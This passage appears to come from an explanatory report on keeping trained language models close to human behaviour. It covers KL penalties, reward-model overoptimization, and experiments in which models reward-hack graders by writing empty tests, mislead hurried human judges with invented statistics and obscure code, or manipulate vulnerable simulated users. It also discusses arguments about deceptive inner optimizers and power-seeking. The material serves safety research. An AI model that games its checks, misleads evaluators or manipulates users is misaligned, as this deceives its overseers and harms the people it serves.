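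A toy example went much better than this worst case. The imitator stood in for a travel agent whose three fussy clients would leave if the restaurant recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million possible descriptions of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of requests, and no client left.

Nobody knew how to build a version of this method for language models. The method needs the lowest probability that any plausible description of human behavior gives to an action, and a language model gives only one prediction. The obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability among them. The 2025 paper expresses reluctance to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is good reason to think the models cover all the important possibilities. Models trained on the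 same web text could all give too much probability to the same strange behavior.

Even a perfect version would fix only the third premise, because selection for approval could still raise the 10% rate of agreement in the table. It would also suppress useful behavior that people have never shown. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves, such as curing malaria by unfamiliar steps. The researchers accept part of this objection, and say their plan offers a route to "decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best performance possible.

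### Attempts to make the idea practical

The most similar practical method, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), combines several models. It picks one of $k$ models at random, samples a candidate answer from it, and compares the probabilities that all $k$ models give that answer. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections in a row, it gives no answer.

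Suppose there are three models and $s$ is 2. If one model gives an answer a probability of 10% and the other two each give it 0.1%, the method accepts it about 3% of the time. However "unsafe" is defined, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the two safest models, and nobody needs to know which two those are.

Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to stop a compromised model from hiding messages or security flaws in its output. They tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation, not on a policy that seeks approval. They warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the method would then often give no answer. It also reproduces any fault that all the models share, which for current chatbots would include flattery.

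Other work keeps the request for help but changes the rule for when to make it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general a learning algorithm must either ask its human mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, their algorithm does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone in situations similar to ones the mentor has already handled and asks in all others. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) also uses a group of plausible theories, but to put an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm.

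*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes reward without using an imitator. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as $-L$, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If $L$ is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving the minimum reward forever is enough to hand control to the mentor.

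They prove that, for a large enough $L$, the reward-seeking part of the agent will never be the first to cause any event with a simple enough description. The theorem about imitators relied on simple, unprecedented events, and here such events make the agent hand over control. But the agent is impossible to compute exactly, it avoids beneficial new events along with harmful ones, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments and workable approximations to future work.

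### Imitation without an optimizer

Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers behind the theorem, also argue against the claim that imitation could lead to human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that did both would be so unlike a person that anyone could tell them apart, and training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people. One weakness of this argument is that nobody has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so history provides little evidence of what people would do with it.

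Much of their paper answers specific objections. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" might be a simpler explanation of some human actions than "achieve this goal as a human would," and that an imitator using the simpler explanation might then seize power to achieve the goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the explanation has to fit all of the imitator's data. A rule that people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few is needlessly complicated, so a good predictor would give it little weight.

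Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that an imitator might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings outside our world are producing its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" at well-chosen moments. Cohen and Hutter answer that such beings would have to pick our world out of many others, and that a hypothesis that specifies our world directly is simpler.

They are less certain about an objection adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which a goal-seeking process inside the network imitates people during training so that it can act on its own goals later. They argue that training would tend to replace this process, since it only allows another part of the network to do the imitating. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends partly on the network's design.

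The reply to Krueger is compatible with the theorem. A good predictor gives little weight to explanations as complicated as the reward-seeking twins, but how often a policy follows them also depends on how it chooses its actions. If the twins hold a millionth of the weight, an imitator that samples its next action will follow one of them on about one in a million such occasions, and best-of-16 over whole plans could raise that to at most 16 in a million. A policy trained for reward under a loose enough KL budget can follow one every time. Cohen and Hutter likewise urge regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

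## Errors in the reward model and the strength of the KL penalty

The safety argument's fourth premise is that the evaluator's errors on human-like proposals are too small to exploit. During training, the evaluator is usually a reward model or an automatic grader, so researchers can compare its scores with a better standard and measure how much damage its errors do. The KL penalty was introduced partly to limit that damage, and it works well against the crudest errors.

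### What the penalty prevents

Ziegler and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. In one test, they took the reward from a classifier of Amazon product reviews and left out the KL penalty. The policy learned to write meaningless strings that scored well, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly."

A KL penalty penalizes such strings heavily. If a policy always gives the same 24-token string, and the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in 1,000, the divergence is 24 × ln 1,000, or about 166 nats. When the researchers instead trained on human comparisons and adjusted $\beta$ to hold the divergence near 10 nats, the text stayed fluent, and labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

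An accident during the same project showed that a policy can stay fluent even when its reward is wrong. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed the penalty in a way that still pulled the policy toward natural language. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

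Their summarizers also stayed fluent, but they copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. They may have learned to do this because labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Copying also improved accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only imitated human summaries.

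Starting reinforcement learning from that imitating model reduced copying to 6% and 30%. The summaries looked more like human ones, but only 11 of 30 and 20 of 30 were accurate. Staying closer to human summaries made the output less accurate because the imitating model paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a learned evaluator fails as optimization gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized policies against a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

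The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the divergence is four times as large. Under reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

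Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

They found that, at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which developers could also achieve by stopping early. At the same divergence, the penalty raised the policy's score from the small reward model, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. The researchers warned that these results might depend on their training settings.

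*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, so overoptimization is not limited to one training procedure. But both studies used an AI system as the final judge, so neither could detect a policy that fools people.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

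The gold score's decline raises the question of whether a KL penalty can ever guarantee real improvement. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is an answer's usefulness and $X$ is the evaluator's error, and find that the answer depends on how rare very large errors are. Light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, become rarer at least exponentially fast as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Personal fortunes are distributed this way, with a few thousands of times larger than the typical one.

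If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, optimizing the reward also increases usefulness. Suppose the reward is the sum of usefulness and error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then raises the average of each by $1/\beta$, at a divergence of $1/\beta^2$ nats. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the reward rises by 4 points and usefulness by 2, so half of the gain in reward comes from usefulness. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the gain would come from usefulness, but usefulness would still rise whenever the reward did. Kwa and colleagues prove that if usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise it without limit.

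If errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can instead behave like the reference model almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer that the evaluator overrates enormously. Suppose an error larger than $t$ points has probability $1/t^3$ under the reference model. A policy that raises this probability to $10/t$ gains at least 10 points of average reward. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with that in a light-tailed case, where the probability is $e^{-t}$.

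| Size of error the policy seeks | How often it gives such an answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 points | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Over 100,000 points | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10 nats |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same reward with less and less divergence from the reference model by exploiting larger and rarer errors. Even if the policy gets 1,000 points instead of 10, its divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero. If usefulness itself is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model is hardly more useful than the reference model. The reward can therefore grow without limit with almost no gain in usefulness. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

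Such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find one. A policy would normally have to produce the overrated answers by chance before training could reinforce them, and a reward of 100,000 points would be easy to notice in the training logs. Kwa and colleagues also think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could allow usefulness to rise.

#### What real reward models look like

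Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat version of Meta's Llama model roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. The smaller model's scores for strings of random tokens also looked light-tailed, but it was unclear whether Starling's did.

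Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also used a search method from jailbreaking research to find inputs that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama would almost never write it, since the natural log of its probability was about −1,340. A policy that used this input just 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points but diverge from Llama by 13 nats, so a KL penalty makes this kind of gibberish exploit pointless for these reward models.

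Two reward models are a small sample, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Other rewards may well have heavier tails, such as a trading agent's profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. A developer can cap the reward, but the agent would then have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

#### Errors that depend on quality

Independent light-tailed errors should only slow improvement, so light tails alone do not explain why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the errors depend on usefulness. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that is true of the answers in its training data. Optimization then produces answers that are longer than anyone wants, so the answers the reward model overrates are also the worse ones.

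If the evaluator's errors depend on how useful an answer is, optimization can stop improving answers even when the evaluator is right on average at every level of usefulness. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the evaluator scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. Its errors on answers within one standard deviation of average usefulness are large but cancel out. Under strong optimization, almost all the highest scores go to overrated middling answers, so usefulness ends up no more than one standard deviation above average, however many excellent answers the policy could give.

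Raters' shared preference for agreement causes errors of this kind. The reward model scores answers too high for being flattering, so the error is systematic and need not be large. The tail measurements are reassuring about enormous, bizarre errors, but they provide no evidence about flattery.

### Why a cap on probability ratios does better

The heavy-tailed strategy makes extremely rare answers much more common. In the first row of the table, the policy raises the probability of an error of more than 1,000 points from one in a billion to one in 100, a ten-million-fold increase. KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that increase, weighted by how often the policy gives such answers, so it stays small.

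A quantilizer directly caps how much more likely any answer can become. Under a tenfold cap, errors over 1,000 points could occur at most once in 100 million answers and would add less than 0.0001 points to the average reward. Nearly all of the available reward then comes from choosing among ordinary answers, whose scores are more likely to reflect their quality.

This works only if the cap stays modest. Kwa and colleagues also studied optimization that keeps only answers whose reward exceeds some threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of usefulness and have sufficiently heavier tails than usefulness does, raising the threshold far enough brings average usefulness down to the reference level. A quantilizer that picks from the top billionth of answers would mostly pick answers that score highly because of errors in the reward model.

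### Strong penalties, weak penalties and usefulness

An automatic grader that awards 0 or 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, but a policy can still exploit it by finding one wrong answer that it always accepts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how well a KL penalty prevents this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself and accepted any solution whose test function finished without an error, so an empty test earned full marks. The researchers ran the real tests separately and counted an answer as reward hacking if its solution was wrong and its own test was certain to pass.

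| Training | Reward hacking under the training prompt | Real accuracy, average over four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| No KL penalty | 49.8% | 44.0% |
| KL penalty on the policy | 0% | 40.3% |
| KL penalty only under the default prompt | 0.2% | 44.2% |

Without a penalty, nearly every wrong solution came with a fake test, and the model hacked 54% of the time even under a prompt that explicitly prohibited it. A KL penalty strong enough to eliminate the hacking kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model under every prompt, so training achieved little. The size of the accuracy loss from the penalty is uncertain, because accuracy without it varied by up to 6 points between runs, more than the average difference between training with and without the penalty.

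The untrained model never wrote a fake test in the evaluation, so this case favors a KL penalty. Even so, the reward for hacking may have outweighed the penalty. The researchers gave the penalty a weight of 0.05, so if full marks are worth 1 point, the best policy could make an answer up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as common as before training. More likely, the penalty slowed the policy's change enough that it never found the loophole. The result might have been different with a longer training run or a model that could already exploit the loophole.

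The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, persona-preserving regularization. They trained the model with a system prompt describing it as a programmer, but applied the KL penalty only to its answers when it had no system prompt. The model could change freely while acting as a programmer, as long as its default behavior stayed the same. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hacking under all prompts early on, so training had few examples of it to reinforce. When they instead used example answers to teach the model to hack, the method did not prevent it, and the model hacked 74% of the time under the training prompt and 11% under others.

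#### A comparison across three kinds of evaluator

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares a KL penalty with gradient regularization, which uses no reference model. Gradient regularization subtracts an amount that grows with how quickly the reward changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. The idea is that a good answer should still score well when worded a little differently, so a very high score that disappears after a small change is probably the evaluator's mistake.

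The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. For general requests, the reward came from a reward model, and the table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. For grade-school math, the table shows accuracy after training with either a language model or a fixed rule as the grader.

| Evaluator during training | Model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
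|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as grader | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as grader | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

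The KL penalty helped whenever the evaluator was a model that the policy could exploit. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 37.5% before training. Training without regularization reduced it to 1.9%, while training with the penalty raised it to 55.5%. In the smaller model's run, the policy had learned to get high scores by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the grader was given the correct answer. When the evaluator was a fixed rule, which is much harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's.

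Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row. The evidence comes from the method's inventors, and the models are far smaller than those in commercial chatbots. The method also does nothing to keep the policy human-like. The researchers acknowledge that it could favor wrong answers whose high scores are stable under small changes. A shared preference for flattery probably produces such scores, since people like compliments in almost any wording.

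### Changing what the penalty measures

Some recent proposals keep a reference but measure the distance from it differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes training language models with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, while KL divergence averages its logarithm, so making a rare answer much more likely raises chi-squared divergence far more. Both heavy-tailed policies in the earlier table have tiny KL divergences, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 10 million. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to $D$ keeps the average error from rising by more than $\sqrt{D}$ times the error's standard deviation under the reference model. This bound therefore holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long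 as their standard deviation is finite.

For rare manipulation, a chi-squared limit allows less than a KL budget but more than a strict cap. Best-of-16 has a chi-squared divergence of at most about 7.3. A policy held to that limit could raise an act that people do once in 1,000 cases to 8.6%, compared with 39% under a KL budget of 2 nats and 1.6% under best-of-16 itself. For an act that people do once in a million cases, the chi-squared limit allows 0.27%, the KL budget 18% and best-of-16 0.0016%. But if the reference model flatters 20% of the time, the chi-squared limit would allow a policy that always flatters, because its divergence is only 4.

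In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that answers that exploit the reward model produce internal representations in it that are far from those of the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers. They penalize answers for being outliers, which gives the policy more freedom in wording than a token-by-token KL penalty does, and they use the share of outliers as a warning sign during training. This method seems better suited to detecting strange answers than common human faults, because an answer that flatters in an ordinary way would probably not be an outlier.

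In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict how the model's parameters may change. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, training runs that ended in reward hacking changed direction much more than clean runs did, so they allow only updates that lie within the directions seen in a clean run. This delayed the exploitation of shortcuts, which is weaker than preventing it, and the method requires a clean run to copy from.

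#### Repairing the evaluator

Another option is to make the reward model harder to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating answers unlike those in its training data. A KL penalty greatly improved policies trained with an ordinary reward model, but policies trained with the pessimistic one did well without any penalty, even when they ended up far from the reference model. Distance from the reference model is therefore a warning sign mainly because ordinary reward models are unreliable far from it.

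Fresh human labels also help. If developers split training into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score rises by $b\,d \ln k$. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Each round also requires more labels and another training run.

People who label only a model's typical answers can miss rare errors in the judge that training then makes common. Suppose a judge scores 99.9% of a model's outputs correctly but gives the other 0.1%, which are bad, 1 point more than good ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so 96% of the final model's outputs are bad. An expert who checked 100 typical outputs before training would have had a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones. A low average error is therefore not enough to satisfy the fourth premise.

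Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze this problem and propose a better way to choose which outputs to label. They work out what the model would produce after training against the current judge, then sample from those outputs, giving extra weight to rarer ones that could become common if the judge's scores changed somewhat. On a clinical note-writing task and a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but using labels on typical outputs did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is reasonably close to the judge's scores, an assumption that developers usually cannot verify.

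### Where developers still use the penalty

Current practice depends on the kind of evaluator. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF and part of most implementations as of 2026. It notes that many alternatives were used in one generation of models and dropped in the next, because developers could simplify training once it was stable.

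Several developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks that a program can check, such as math and coding. Ackermann and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, as examples, but say that the Kimi team kept a penalty that year to stabilize training. Lambert's lecture lists Kimi K2 and K3 among the systems without one, so the two accounts may refer to different Kimi models. Neither source gives the number of developers that have dropped the penalty.

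Dropping the KL penalty speeds up learning and gives a model more room to improve, since solving hard problems may require reasoning in ways its reference model rarely does. The grade-school math results suggest that dropping it removes little protection when a fixed rule does the grading, at least for small models.

Gao and colleagues point out that even without a KL penalty, PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself. In their experiments, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain. But it restricts only the speed of change, so the policy can still drift far over many updates.

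Much then depends on whether the checker is as reliable as it seems. The LeetCode problems were checkable too, but the model trained without a penalty exploited a single loophole in the grader to fake its tests in half of its answers.

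## Experiments on whether trained models mislead human judges

The fake tests in the LeetCode experiment fooled an automatic grader, but a person who read them would have seen that they tested nothing. The safety argument's fourth premise, that the evaluator's errors are too small to exploit, is harder to check when the evaluator is a person, because researchers can compare a reward model with human ratings but have to compare human ratings with the truth. Stiennon and colleagues treated people's preferences between summaries as the measure of quality, so they could not have detected summaries that misled the judges.

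A better test uses questions with known answers and gives the judges too little time or information to find the answers themselves. To test the human-likeness constraint too, researchers would have to repeat the training with tighter and looser limits on how far the model can move from human-like behavior. The main experiments with human judges show how easily a model can mislead people, but they did not vary this limit, so they provide only indirect evidence about what a KL penalty prevents.

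### Judging answers against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right. The researchers trained models on two tasks, and people spent about 150 hours judging answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. The judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide. Reading it all would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so they could check only parts of it.

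In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

Both models were first trained by imitation, one on arguments collected in an earlier study of debate and the other on the benchmark's correct programs. For the reading task, the researchers then tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the general one on judgments from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

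In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because the people they observed wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the rule's results and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but people approved them more often and made more mistakes.

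| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

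According to the paper's table, false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 percentage points for programming after training. The abstract gives these increases as percentages, but in relative terms, people approved wrong answers about 60% more often.

In the comparison with the task-specific reward model, approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points but overall approval rose by only 6, so people probably approved fewer of the correct answers than before. Training seems to have both made the model more convincing and made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

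The exact sizes of the false-approval rates are uncertain because each comparison used only about 100 questions, the ones that both versions of the model got wrong. Between 71% and 90% of judges made more mistakes with the trained model, although the programming result came from only ten judges and was barely statistically significant. Carelessness does not explain the extra mistakes, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

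#### How the answers misled people

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also argued more consistently. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed that its argument was flawed.

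The trained programming model used fewer helper functions and more complicated loops and conditions. Judges found this code hard to follow, so they relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the starting model's wrong program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but all of the judge's.

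People also make up statistics and write tangled code, so a rule that required only that a person could have written each answer would have allowed all of this behavior.

These judges took no part in the training, so the models had learned the misleading behavior from the reward. Wen and colleagues checked this by training other models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less. The misleading behavior therefore came from flaws in the reward and was not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

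The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to sabotage code.

### The reward model that never received the story

In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reported serious problems with the reading experiment. They had planned to build on the study, and first reran the training with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time.

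This may be because, in the code, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It could not determine which answer was right, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

The policy was missing most of the story too, because the code cut each one off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. It was not enough in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples, so for most questions the policy could only guess and then defend its guess.

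They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

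Another run kept the new model and instructions but again left out the text missing from the original run. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer, but not fully why the original model got slightly worse. The older model or its instructions must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which goes further than this run supports.

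The reanalysis covered one of the three comparisons and involved no human judges. Carroll had jointly led the experiments on simulated users by Williams and colleagues, and the reanalysis accepts that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But it argues that the experiment it reanalyzed provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

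#### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real judges often have no time to check a long article and a reward model without the article simulates this. The researchers did not instruct the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception, or explicitly reward deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentions these choices, which they regarded as bugs that a developer would want to fix.

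The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Overseers do approve reports without reading the sources, so a reward model that has learned from them could also miss errors that the sources would reveal. But the hurried judges in this study could look things up in the passage, and the reward model could not. A policy without the relevant part of the story usually has no honest way to do well, and few developers would choose to train a model to answer questions about a text it cannot read.

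#### What remains of the finding

The reanalysis does not change the human measurements. People who could see the passage approved more wrong answers from the trained model, and the programming judges approved more wrong programs. Tricks that a policy learns against an automatic reward can therefore work on people who had no part in the training. But the reading results are no longer good evidence that a normal training setup produces such tricks.

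The programming result has held up better. Its reward came from running tests, so a missing story could not distort it. But the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment.

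A more accurate model can also reduce the number of mistakes people accept, even if its remaining mistakes are very convincing. After the original training with the general reward model, about half of the model's answers were wrong, and people approved about 70% of the wrong ones. So about 35% of all its answers were wrong but approved, up from about 22% before training. The repaired model was wrong only 28% of the time. If people also approved 70% of its wrong answers, about 20% of all its answers would be wrong but approved. Nobody has measured how often people approve the repaired model's wrong answers.

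Neither version of the experiment tests the human-likeness constraint. Wen and colleagues trained with PPO but do not report the strength of a KL penalty or how far the models moved from their starting points. The training code evidently included a penalty, because Chandna and colleagues list it among the settings they adjusted for the new model. Whatever its strength, the penalty did not stop the original models from misleading people. The large improvement in the reanalysis probably came from the added information, since accuracy stayed near chance without it.

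### Manipulation aimed at a few simulated users

A chatbot may know much more about its user than a model usually knows about a paid judge. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the chatbots used such knowledge to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of simulated users who would reward it. No real people took part, so the experiment shows what this kind of feedback can teach a model, but not how often real users would give it.

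The training used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers marked as good or bad. Its closeness limit is a coefficient, also written $\beta$, that discourages departures from a reference model. The coefficient was 0.1 in most runs. That setting did not prevent manipulation, but the experiment did not compare settings, so it cannot show what a stronger limit would have done.

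Repeated selection helps explain how quickly the behavior appeared. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. If manipulative answers always got the highest rating, and each round of training perfectly copied the best sixteenth, their share would rise from 0.1% to 1.6%, 26% and then 100% in three rounds. Real training is less exact, but the behavior still took only a few rounds to appear, even though the model had already been through safety training.

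#### How the chatbot identified vulnerable users

In one variant, the researchers replaced the hints of gullibility in users' profiles with an arbitrary clue, favorite color, giving vulnerable users red belongings and the others blue ones. The chatbot learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful.

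When the profiles and opening messages gave no clue, the chatbot had to rely on how users replied. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with everyone else.

Targeting also weakens any limit on a model's average divergence from its reference model. Suppose the model always gives 2% of users a manipulative answer that the reference model would give them once in 1,000 times, and treats everyone else exactly as the reference model would. The divergence is 6.9 nats for the targeted users but only 0.14 nats on average, so a developer who tracked only the average would probably miss the change. A KL penalty on each conversation works better here because it subtracts $6.9\beta$ from the reward whenever the model manipulates someone.

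#### Attempts to remove the manipulation

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. The tests also missed much of the problem, since scores on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after the harmful training, and didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

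The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this subtler behavior even though it was given the error message and told that hiding errors was deceptive.

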